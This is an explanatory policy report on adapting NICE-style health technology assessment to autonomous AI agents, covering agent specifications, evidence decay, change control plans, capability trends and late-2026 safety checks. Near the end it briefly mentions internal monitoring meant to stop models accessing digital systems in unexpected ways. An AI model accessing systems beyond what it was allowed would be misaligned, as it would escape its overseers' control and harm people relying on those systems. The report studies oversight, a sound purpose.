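# Using health technology assessment methods to appraise autonomous AI agents

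## What health technology assessment does, and why it might suit AI agents

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic comparison of a health technology's effects, costs and wider consequences with those of the alternatives, to inform a decision about its use. "Technology" here covers drugs, devices, tests, surgical procedures and, more recently, software. Many countries have a public body that does this work, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments are worth paying for. Governments, public services and large employers now face a similar choice about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long pieces of work with little human direction. They have to decide whether to recommend an agent to their staff, or require it, and what they would need to know first.

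HTA takes place after a regulator has decided whether a company may sell a product. For medicines in the UK, the regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which judges whether a drug is acceptably safe and works as its maker claims. The HTA body then assesses whether the drug is better than what patients already get, and whether the improvement is worth the price. A product can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, if a new blood-pressure tablet works exactly as well as an old generic one but costs twenty times as much, the health service has no reason to buy it, even though the regulator has no grounds to keep it off the market because it lowers blood pressure and does no unusual harm.

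NICE follows that order. According to *Developing the guidance*, a chapter of its manual, NICE publishes no final guidance until a product has UK regulatory approval and a price that NICE knows or can work out. But NICE's work overlaps with the regulatory process. In the UK government's description of the pathway for new medicines, topic selection and scoping are among the steps that begin before the company applies to the regulator.

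The field is about fifty years old. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office's studies of medical technology later that decade helped to found the field. Congress closed the office in 1995. From 1993, Australia required companies that wanted a government subsidy for a new drug to show that the drug was cost-effective. The UK government set up NICE in 1999, in part because patients' chances of getting a new drug depended on where they lived. EU member states began joint clinical assessments in January 2025, starting with cancer medicines and advanced therapies such as gene therapy. These assessments compare only clinical effects, and each country still judges price and value for itself.

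### A NICE appraisal from start to finish

According to NICE's *How we develop technology appraisal guidance*, an appraisal begins with a scope, a document that fixes which patients, treatment and questions the appraisal covers. NICE calls the treatment under appraisal the intervention, and lists as comparators the treatments that the NHS already uses and that the new one could displace. Patient groups, professional bodies, NHS England, the manufacturer and the makers of the comparators can all comment on the draft scope. The health department then formally refers the topic to NICE.

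The company then submits its evidence, including unpublished studies. Its medical director must sign a statement that the company has disclosed all the trial data needed to address the scope, and the company must agree to let regulators share the data they hold with NICE. NICE also charges the company for the appraisal.

NICE then pays an independent university group, such as those at York, Sheffield and Warwick, to review the submission. The group reruns the company's analyses, adds its own and writes a report for an independent committee. The committee meets in public and hears from clinicians, patients and the NHS managers who buy care. It considers how well the treatment works and how much the NHS would pay for each extra quality-adjusted life year (one year of life in full health, or an equivalent longer period in poorer health). It compares that cost with a threshold, now £25,000 to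 £35,000. The government sets this threshold, as NICE's chief executive, Jonathan Benger, explained to the UK Parliament.

If the committee is inclined to refuse the treatment, or to allow it for fewer patients than the regulator did, NICE publishes draft guidance and gives stakeholders four weeks to respond. The committee then meets again, usually two months after its first meeting. If the committee is inclined to approve the treatment, NICE skips this first draft and the consultation. In both cases, participating organisations can appeal against the final draft before NICE issues its guidance. For some kinds of technology, the guidance legally requires the NHS to fund the treatment.

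Very little of this procedure is medical. The company knows most about its product and has most reason to oversell it, so the company makes the case, an academic group with nothing to sell critiques that case, and a committee independent of both decides. The developer of an AI agent is in the same position as the drug company, so a body appraising agents could probably borrow this division of roles largely unchanged. It is much less clear whether it could also borrow the methods, which were developed for products that stay the same after approval.

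### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent given a tenant's repair request might read the email, look up the tenancy, check which contractor covers the district, book a visit, write back to the tenant and file a note, deciding at each point what to do next. Agents on sale in late 2026 write and repair software, search the web, fill in forms and send messages. Most are sold for general use, so the same product might handle repairs in one office and reconcile accounts in another.

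Medicine has a few systems that come close. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026) describes one for online urgent care, which another team tested on 500 real patient encounters. Several agents with separate roles question the patient, pull the answers together, write the notes, list possible diagnoses, and propose tests and treatment. A clinician then reviews the result. The system's recommendations broadly matched those of clinicians. Hill and colleagues are not reassured by this alone, because a system with a high average rate of agreement can still make rare, severe errors, and a mistake made while questioning the patient can affect every later step.

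They also draw on a 2025 discussion paper from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It explains that developers get this behaviour from a model by connecting it to tools and to "scaffolds", supporting software that lets the model plan, put its tasks in order and carry them out with less prompting. The department warned that such systems could appear competent and then go wrong on tasks with many steps. Agents have become much more capable since then and presumably fail less often, but greater capability does not show how well a controlled test predicts what an agent will do in a busy office.

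### Permitting, recommending and requiring

Short of banning an agent, an employer or a government can permit staff to use it, recommend that they do, or require them to.

Permitting staff to use an agent requires the least evidence. Those who find it useful will use it and the rest will not, and someone who chooses badly mostly wastes their own time. The employer still has to know that the agent won't leak records or harm third parties, which is the kind of question a regulator deals with. Recommending the agent is a bigger step. People assume that somebody has checked it, so they stop checking for themselves, and money and attention go to the agent instead of other uses. Requiring the agent also removes the choice not to use it, even for an office where it does worse than the old procedure. A good average result is then no longer enough, and the appraisal body (the organisation that weighs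 the evidence and says whether a technology should be used) has to find out who would be worse off.

Evidence that an AI agent is safe does not show that it is worth using. An agent might handle a housing department's repair requests without ever leaking data or sending a plumber to the wrong address, and save the staff 100 hours a month. If the staff spend 110 hours a month checking its work, the department would be better off without it. Neither the safety evidence nor a count of the hours saved would show this.

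For permitted use, buyers can probably work out value for themselves, and an official verdict would only get in their way. The case for an official verdict is stronger in public services, where the people who choose a system seldom pay for it or live with the results, and where independent evidence is scarce. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* puts NHS England's AI programme at £10 billion over three years, with forecast benefits of £41 billion. It contrasts this with new medicines, which go through regulatory approval and appraisal by NICE, and are expected to have randomised trials, before wide adoption. There are similar concerns outside health. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports a warning in May 2026 from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, that claims about AI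 productivity were shaping government policy and spending. Estimates of savings as high as £45 billion a year had informed the UK's 2025 Spending Review, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, but the underlying studies often measured time or money saved and paid less attention to the outcomes that matter for public services.

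A better objection is that appraisal is too slow. An appraisal with a consultation and two committee meetings takes months, and the developer may have replaced the agent by the time the guidance comes out. HTA bodies have already faced this problem with medical AI.

### How far HTA bodies have gone with AI

NICE has published 17 pieces of guidance on AI-based medical devices since 2023 and plans four more in 2026/27, according to its delivery plan for that year, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*. Some of the published guidance covers software that works autonomously, in areas such as the early detection of skin cancer. NICE runs a quicker, lighter evaluation for early-stage products, as it did for five tools that help clinicians spot fractures.

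NICE has been cautious about AI. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* (Leonard, Warttig and Gildea, November 2025) reviewed 16 NICE documents on technologies that use AI, about two-thirds of them published and the rest in development. Ten of the 16 limited the AI to research because the evidence was insufficient. NICE also declined to recommend software that finds and measures lung nodules on CT scans. It has backed other products, including software that detects strokes on brain scans and software that plans radiotherapy. *NHS to use AI-supported digital tools for accessing therapy services* reports draft guidance under which the NHS could use two tools that collect information from people seeking talking therapy, as part of a three-year programme to test how well the tools work.

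So an HTA body can appraise AI and is willing to answer "not yet", which is encouraging for extending the practice to agents. But most of these products do one narrow job, such as reading one kind of image, and a clinician usually oversees them. The autonomous skin-cancer software is closer to an agent because it can act without a clinician, but unlike an agent, it always does the same task.

Other bodies have worked on what an appraisal of AI should cover. Health Technology Wales, NICE's Welsh counterpart, drew up a checklist after its first AI assessments. Batten, Needham-Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Health Technology Assessments Of Artificial Intelligence*, list its seven areas:

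- the model and its training data
- the AI's place in the course of care
- the patients it is for, and gaps in the evidence on subgroups
- who uses it and what training they need
- barriers and inequities in its use
- continued monitoring
- data security and usability

With "patients" changed to "the people affected", most of that list would serve for an agent in a tax office.

For *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024) surveyed 46 experts, nearly all of them European, in two rounds. The experts rated 65 topics, 45 from the standard European framework for HTA and 20 from the literature on AI. A topic counted as critical if at least 70 per cent of the panel gave it seven or more out of nine. Forty-eight topics passed, including 14 of the 20 new ones, so the standard framework leaves out a good deal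 that these experts think an assessment of AI needs. Accuracy ranked highest among the topics. Among the framework's areas, organisational matters, meaning how a service has to change to use the technology, ranked lowest. These rankings need rechecking before anyone applies them to agents, because the survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023, when few of the panel can have had general-purpose AI in mind, and was part of a project to build a diagnostic tool for dementia.

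Hill and colleagues take nearly the opposite view on organisation. Their February 2026 report, the most thorough treatment of the subject so far, was written for NICE's Decision Support Unit, a research group based at the University of Sheffield. It represents their own judgement, and NICE does not have to follow it. They count a technology as frontier AI, whatever its size or novelty, if its effects, costs and risks depend on how an organisation configures, connects and governs it, and if it can change in ways that matter after deployment. Their standard example is a "copilot" inside a patient-record system, which drafts notes and retrieves information. Its effect on patients depends on which data it can reach, whether a clinician must approve its output and whether it can trigger further actions. Its supplier may also alter it remotely at any time. A locked program that only reports whether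 a chest X-ray shows a suspected collapsed lung would not normally qualify. A general agent would easily meet the definition, although Hill and colleagues were writing only about health and care.

The paper's central finding is that the system people end up using may differ from the one that was evaluated. The paper acknowledges that much of this problem is familiar, since evidence on drugs also ages as rival treatments improve and patients change. With frontier AI, the intervention itself also changes often. Its model, instructions, data sources or safety controls may change, sometimes without a new version number. Evidence can therefore be sound when a committee reads it but no longer describe the system in use a few months later.

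From this they draw twelve recommendations, which they sort by how easily NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility for NICE | What Hill and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| High, in the near term | Justify the comparator when setting the scope; reflect costs and effects over the product's whole life; treat the AI and the people working with it as one intervention; make suppliers disclose intended use, limits and known failures |
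| Moderate, after some piloting | Tie guidance to a version, configuration and scope of use, with events named in advance that reopen the appraisal; analyse how far evidence transfers to UK services; use conditional recommendations with stop criteria; add a short frontier AI checklist |
| Lower, in the longer term | Require a structured specification of the system; require a plan for managing changes to it; count the work of buying, connecting and securing it; build up NICE's own expertise |

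The bottom row presents a difficulty because a precise specification of the system is the first of the twelve recommendations, and several others depend on it. Guidance can't be tied to a configuration that nobody has written down. Yet Hill and colleagues place this specification among the hardest recommendations to achieve, for a body with 27 years of practice and a regulator working alongside it. An appraisal body for agents would start without that experience or a regulator to work with.

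The report also draws on little direct evidence about AI agents. Of the 37 documents the team reviewed in full, 17 were guidance, policy or framework papers, 18 were peer-reviewed studies or reviews, and only two, both preprints, reported early results on highly autonomous or agentic systems. The diagnosis rests mostly on reasoning from how these products work. The reasoning is persuasive, but nobody has yet measured how often an update to a deployed system overturns the result of an appraisal.

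### Proposals outside health

There seems to be no published proposal for a body that would appraise general AI agents as NICE appraises drugs and then say whether governments or employers should recommend or require them. The closest is *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025), in which Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for adding a centre to the UK's What Works Centres, which gather evidence for policy in fields such as education and crime prevention. NICE is the oldest of these centres, and Parker holds it up as the example. The new centre would start from a public-sector problem, such as slow benefits assessments, and compare AI with other ways of solving it. It could consider value for money and effects on the professions as well as time saved on tasks, and it could advise on general-purpose tools that existing bodies feel unequipped to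 judge. This is similar in spirit to HTA, but the centre Parker describes would review evidence and support officials in their choices without requiring a formal submission from the developer or issuing binding recommendations.

Schools in England have gone further in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute had found schools relying too heavily on marketing material and saw a case for an expert body to evaluate AI products for teaching and offer guidance on general-purpose AI. The Department for Education has since funded a pilot, which began in April 2025 and was due to run until March 2026. Its procedure resembles a drug appraisal. Under the Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026), suppliers submit a portfolio of evidence and trained reviewers judge it against set criteria. Seven appointed board members then ratify the outcomes, according to the College's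 *EdTech Evidence Board appointed board announcement*. The pilot included only a small number of suppliers, and it covers products for teaching and learning, which have a narrower purpose than a general agent.

A second English programme produces new evidence on such products, including some that use generative AI. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes a plan for up to 100 rapid evaluations in schools and colleges, after which the foundation will spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or other robust evaluations of the most promising products. Drug companies pay for their own trials, but here a charity and a government department bear much of the cost. A body appraising agents might need similar funding where developers have no reason to run a trial that could embarrass them.

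AI governance researchers have also looked to medicine, but mainly for what happens after approval. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the American and European systems for reporting drug side effects as a model for monitoring the capabilities of AI systems in use, on the grounds that most deployments are routine and a few call for rapid intervention. Such a system could detect an agent that had begun to do harm, but it would not show whether a harmless agent had been worth buying.

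## Specifying the agent, its version and its permitted use

A drug is the same molecule after approval as it was in the trials, so a committee can identify the treatment by naming the drug, the dose and the patients it is for. An AI agent cannot be identified so briefly, because its developer and the office that uses it can both change it while it keeps its name. Hill and colleagues, for example, describe a record-system copilot. If researchers tested it in a clinic where people sign every note, they would learn little about risk or workload in a clinic where it acts unless somebody overrides it.

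### What a specification contains

Hill and colleagues want companies to describe the whole system that people will use, part by part:

- the core model or models
- the software that coordinates prompts, rules, tools and calls to the model
- any component that fetches documents or data while the system runs
- the prompt templates
- the safety filters
- the points where people check or override the output
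- the intended users
- the connections to other software

They would add the tasks that the recommendation doesn't cover and the safeguards, such as restricted functions, that keep users from attempting them. If a system acts partly on its own, they want to know which steps it takes alone and which a person must confirm.

*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) sets out a standard "agent card" for describing health agents. The card separates three things that people tend to conflate when they refer to "the model": the role a model plays inside the agent, such as planning; the versioned model that fills this role; and the deployment, which is the copy that runs on a particular provider's servers with particular settings. Two offices could use the same model and still see different behaviour because their providers run it differently. The card also separates an agent's outputs from the actions it proposes.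 In a benefits office, a summary of a claimant's file would be an output, while stopping a payment would be a proposed action.

Published studies of agents seldom go into this much detail. Li and Tao had a language model score 279 papers on health agents for the completeness of their reporting. Of the papers to which each category applied, 84.6 per cent described the agent's architecture and running conditions incompletely, but only 25.8 per cent reported the evaluation incompletely. Among the papers with incomplete descriptions of the agent, 188 gave some of the architecture and 32 gave none. The exact percentages are uncertain because no panel of people checked the scores and the papers came from the reference lists of two earlier reviews. Still, an appraisal body that relied on published studies would often struggle to match a result to a product.

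### A specification for a benefits agent

Suppose a government department wants an agent to help with new claims for housing support. The specification might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Check that a new claim is complete, ask for missing documents, calculate the award and draft a decision |
| Model | One named and dated version, on one provider's servers, with recorded settings and no automatic upgrades |
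| Instructions | Version 14 of the department's instructions, with the current benefit rules attached |
| Tools | Document reader, award calculator, case system and letter templates; no web browser |
| Data access | The claimant's own file, plus rent and tax records for that household; no memory carried from one claim to the next |
| Permissions | May send standard requests for documents; may not issue a decision or make a payment |
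| Human review | An officer reads the evidence and decides every claim; a second officer decides one claim in twenty again without seeing the agent's draft |
| Users | Trained claims officers in three processing centres |
| Excluded uses | Fraud investigation, recovery of overpayments, appeals, disability assessments and advice to claimants |

The intervention includes the officers as well as the software. The agent saves more of their time if they only glance at its draft than if they read all the evidence before deciding, but more of its mistakes then reach claimants. A trial in which officers checked carefully would be poor evidence for an office where a backlog makes officers hurry, even with identical software.

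The specification also has to allow some changes. Benefit rates and rules usually change every year, and an agent that followed last year's rules would get many claims wrong. Guidance that applied only while every instruction stayed the same would lapse within months. So the specification needs to separate the parts that the department may alter freely from those that it may not.

### Evidence decay and its remedies

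A specification describes an agent on one date, and the evidence goes out of date as the agent changes, which Hill and colleagues call evidence decay. *Suitability of the Current Health Technology Assessment* (Farah, Borget and colleagues, 2024), a review that drew on 78 publications, also lists the pace of technical change among the barriers to assessing AI-based medical devices. Evidence decay is unavoidable for a general agent that its developer keeps improving. Some medical AI largely avoids it, such as DERM, the skin-cancer software that can work without a clinician, because its algorithm is fixed.

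NICE used to rely on the calendar. Its guidance often promised a review after a set period, but Hill and colleagues report that NICE carried out relatively few of these reviews and found them hard to prioritise. Hence their proposal to tie guidance to a version and scope of use, with review triggers, the changes named in advance that reopen an appraisal. Their shortlist includes changes to:

- the intended use, or the company's claims
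- the people or the setting
- the system's role or its degree of autonomy
- major connections to other software
- the safety measures

Developments during use can also be a trigger, such as new safety problems, worse performance for one group of people, or a clear change in the resources the service consumes.

The benefits agent's appraisal would reopen if the agent were allowed to refuse claims without an officer, given a new model or extended to pensioners, or if successful appeals rose among claimants who speak little English. The yearly change in benefit rates would not reopen it, as long as the agent passed a test on the new rules.

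It is hard to decide how large a change must be to require a review. According to expert discussions of adaptive AI cited by Hill and colleagues, a very strict threshold gives developers a reason to make updates quietly to avoid a review, while a lax one lets changes that alter the product's value go through without scrutiny. Small updates can also add up. A developer that adjusts prompts, data sources and safety filters every month may never make a change that looks important, yet after a year the system's accuracy may have shifted, or its users may rely on it more.

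Somebody also has to report the change. The developer may not know that an office has started using its agent for a different group of claimants, and the office may not know that the developer has altered a filter. Hill and colleagues therefore recommend contracts that state who tracks versions, who monitors changes and who starts a review. These terms help only with changes that somebody knows about, so surveillance is needed to detect unannounced ones.

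### Agreeing changes in advance

Their remaining remedy is a change plan, an idea they borrow from US device regulation. The maker of a medical device normally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a significantly changed version. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, which lets the maker carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

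A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making each one, and assesses their benefits and risks, separately and in combination. The protocol covers the data, any retraining, the tests, the results that the new version must achieve, and how the maker will release it and tell users.

The plan covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and these must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA advises makers to include only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Retraining an image-reading program to make it more accurate could qualify, as could adapting it to a new make of scanner. If a change falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests, the maker must follow the ordinary process for changing a device. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is advisory,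 and plans are optional.

Hill and colleagues would have a committee read such plans to see which larger changes are likely and decide at the outset which of them should trigger a review. They do not want NICE to approve the plans, because that would duplicate the regulator's work. If a system keeps learning from use, they would also have the company state what data it may learn from, how often it may update and what prevents its performance from drifting.

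A plan of this kind would suit part of the benefits agent quite well. The department could agree in advance how it will test each year's rules, a redesigned claim form or new wording in letters. Replacing the model is harder to plan for. The plan could name the replacement as an expected change, but nobody can describe beforehand everything a new general-purpose model will do differently, so confidence in it would have to come almost entirely from the tests.

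### How one developer tests each change

One detailed published example of such testing comes from Canvas Medical, a US company that sells an electronic patient record. Its agent, Hyperscribe, listens to a medical visit and turns the conversation into structured updates to the patient's chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by a team from the company and outside clinicians, describes a rule that every change must go through the full benchmark before release.

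The benchmark has 823 cases, of which 736 come from real visits by 168 patients and the rest are synthetic. For each case, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, and picked the best and the worst. Each then wrote a list of weighted criteria for a good note. Twenty clinicians produced 1,646 lists in total, and an automated scorer marked new notes against them. The team tested seven versions, generating ten notes per case with each, or about 57,000 notes.

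| Version | What changed | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Structured parameters | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detection by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

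The median barely changed over the first three rounds of engineering. It jumped with the arrival of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Canvas Medical does not control. An appraisal of version 4 would have been out of date as soon as version 5 appeared, and would have understated the product's performance. This is a good reason to name the exact model in a specification and to review the appraisal when the model changes, even if everyone expects an improvement.

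The scores still varied widely, with the standard deviation falling only from 33 points to about 28. Since three-quarters of the notes scored 80 per cent or above, a spread that wide means some of the others must have scored very badly. An appraisal body would need to know which patients those notes concerned.

Shah and colleagues put the computing cost at about $3,600 for each version, so retesting is cheap. The clinicians' time was the main expense, at 919 hours including training, although tests of later versions could reuse the criteria they wrote. A language model also wrote a set of criteria for every case at about two cents a set, compared with about $29.50 for a clinician's. If an appraisal body used the model's criteria to save money, its definition of good work would come from a model.

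Clinicians' comments from live use also became more favourable. Between September and December 2025, the share reporting errors fell from 79 to 30 per cent, and the share with praise rose from 14 to 45 per cent. These figures rest on only 107 comments, from early adopters who may be unusually keen. The comments did reveal problems that the benchmark could not, such as users being unable to stop a paused recording. The issues the team is investigating include data from one patient contaminating another's record, with no clear cause.

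The study shows that a small company can retest an agent after every major change, but its scores measure the quality of notes, not whether patients did better. The developer also tested its own product inside its own record system, and a developer that keeps reusing the same 823 cases may gradually tune its agent to them. For the benefits agent, the department or an independent group should probably hold the test cases and keep some of them secret.

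### Capabilities that double every few months

New models arrive quickly enough to cause trouble for the appraisal timetable. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance that an agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$ is

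$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the agent succeeds half the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Time horizons on tasks that are largely about software are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If a health service funds a drug for three years while researchers collect evidence, the drug is the same at the end. Over three years at METR's rate, time horizons would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase. They would grow about tenfold even during a one-year appraisal. The department would probably have moved on to another version of an agent by the time a long study of it was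 finished.

New versions would make refusals out of date more often than approvals. If new versions are usually better, an agent that was worth using two years ago probably still is, but one that the appraisal body turned down for making too many mistakes may since have stopped making them. A new version could still do worse on some cases, such as claims from self-employed people, even if it does better on average.

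The agent's value need not rise anywhere near a thousandfold in three years, because the work itself limits how useful extra capability can be. If a housing claim takes an officer 40 minutes and an agent can already handle it, the department gains little when the agent becomes able to do a month-long task. The department would care more about reliability, and a 50 per cent success rate is no use to it. Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a fifth as long. On the same curve, it would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about eight minutes. The curve can't be trusted that far out, but the example shows that a long time horizon may be weak evidence that an agent can do routine work that has to be right nearly every time.

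Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

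The time horizons are less certain than their trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Measured human times are especially scarce for long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

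The kind of task matters too. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. METR's own update is consistent with this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A benefits claim involves both kinds of work. Software can check the arithmetic of an award, but deciding whether a tenancy between relatives is genuine takes judgement.

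Results from real workplaces are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap might be smaller for claims processing, because research at an AI company is unusually hard. Even so, METR's trend is better evidence that a version will soon be out of date than of how much its successor will be worth.

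### Appraising a version, a class or a process

An appraisal body could appraise each version separately. This gives the clearest answer because the evidence and the recommendation concern the same version. It works if the department can freeze the agent for long enough to benefit from the result. But suppliers retire old models, and a frozen agent misses improvements and security fixes. If every version needed a full appraisal, most of the guidance would probably describe agents that were no longer sold.

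The body could instead appraise a class of agents by publishing the task, the permissions and a pass mark, and allowing any agent that passed to do the work. NICE did something a little like this when it evaluated five fracture-detection tools together, and health services routinely treat generic tablets from different factories as interchangeable. A class recommendation would still apply after a change of version, and new suppliers could enter under it. However, agents with the same score may have nothing else in common, whereas generic tablets share an active ingredient. One agent might make small errors in many awards, and another might fail badly on the claims of people with two jobs. A pass mark also stops being informative once every agent on the market can reach it.

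A more radical approach is to appraise the developer's process for changing the agent. Auditors would look at how the company tests a new version, who can block its release, how quickly the company can return to the old one and whom it tells. Hyperscribe is an example of what they might examine. If the process is well run, one appraisal could cover dozens of updates, but a bad version can still get through a sound process. Auditors would also have to examine the department, because the developer controls only part of the intervention. The department writes the instructions and decides how officers check the work.

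For public services, the most workable arrangement is probably to combine a full appraisal of one version in one use with testing of each later version. Later versions would have to match the appraised one on test cases that the developer does not hold, both overall and for groups of claimants who might fare worse. A change plan would list the updates that could be approved on this test alone, and any change to permissions, human review or the people affected would go back to the committee. Hyperscribe's costs suggest that the repeated testing would be affordable, but writing the cases would cost more, and in a benefits office some would need rewriting whenever the rules changed. No appraisal body has tried this combination on a general agent, so its costs and its ability to catch harmful changes are unknown.

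### One agent, thousands of uses

HTA bodies appraise a drug for one indication at a time, meaning a particular condition in a particular group of patients. If NICE recommends a cancer drug for lung tumours, the recommendation does not cover breast tumours, and the company must submit new evidence for those. The number of indications is manageable because each one usually needs its own trials and licence.

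A general agent takes on a new use when somebody types a new request. Hill and colleagues see the same difficulty in general-purpose medical models, which switch between tasks according to the prompt and the information they retrieve. They conclude that an appraisal has to concern a defined use rather than rest on broad claims about capability. That seems right outside health too, because an agent's success at summarising planning objections is weak evidence that it can assess benefit claims.

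NICE publishes only a handful of pieces of guidance on AI-based devices a year, and a single department might find a thousand uses for an agent, so an appraisal body would have to leave most uses unappraised. It could keep full appraisals for uses that an employer wants to require or recommend widely, that affect many people, or that affect people who have no say in them. Staff who want help rewording an internal memo could use any agent their employer permits.

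The body could also avoid repeating work by keeping a common file on what stays the same across uses, such as the model, the provider's security and the way the developer releases updates. Each use would then need a shorter file on permissions, human review, results and costs. Some evidence might carry over between similar uses. An agent that reliably spots missing documents in housing claims may do so in childcare claims, if the documents are similar and an officer still decides. The body would have to check those conditions each time, much as NICE checks whether the results of a foreign trial apply to English patients.

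Some excluded uses are hard to prevent. Doctors may prescribe a drug outside its licence, but they know they are doing so and take responsibility for it, whereas a claims officer might use the agent for an excluded purpose without noticing. The department can stop the benefits agent from recovering overpayments by giving it no access to the payment system. It can't so easily stop an officer from asking the agent whether a claimant seems honest, because the agent needs only the claimant's file to reply. The department would have to rely on training and checks of the agent's logs to deal with uses that restricted permissions can't prevent.

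## Safety approval and harm to third parties

NICE can concentrate on value because a regulator has already dealt with safety. Hill and colleagues want NICE to keep this division of work for medical AI. Suppliers would set out the regulatory and security assurance they already have, and NICE would rely on it instead of repeating it.

General agents have no equivalent of a drug licence. The benefits agent would have undergone some checks before appraisal, but no public authority would have declared it safe for processing claims.

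HTA also considers effects on a narrow range of people. NICE's standard method counts health effects on patients, and sometimes on their carers, as well as costs to the NHS and social care. This usually leaves out little, because a treatment such as a blood-pressure tablet seldom harms anyone but the patient. However, an AI agent that sends messages, changes records and accesses other computers can harm people who don't know it exists.

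### The checks that exist in late 2026

Developers do most of the safety checking themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company will add when a model acquires one of these capabilities. Each company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can later rewrite the framework.

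The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, provide an outside check by testing some models before release, with the developers' agreement. They concentrate on threats to national security and public safety, such as cyberattacks. A benefits department could learn almost nothing about miscalculated awards from a reassuring result on cyberattacks.

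In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks on each company, including evaluation by outsiders and oversight by an independent committee of its board. President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies have since agreed dates for carrying it out, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will hire its own auditor, whereas a drug company does not choose the academics who review its evidence for NICE.

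One of the promised controls, internal monitoring, is relevant to agents. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as wanting this monitoring to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If an auditor published evidence that the monitoring worked, an appraisal body could use that evidence.

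The US government has also begun to see models before the public does. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which took them off the market until 1 July. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. The think tank is a critic of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

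The framework is still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. An appraisal body can't treat clearance under an unpublished standard as evidence of safety, because it can't tell what the model had to do to pass. Access to an agent can also end suddenly, which rarely happens with drugs. In the June episode, a department that had required its officers to use one of the two Anthropic models would have lost it for 19 days. Anyone who requires the use of an agent therefore needs staff who can still do the work without it.

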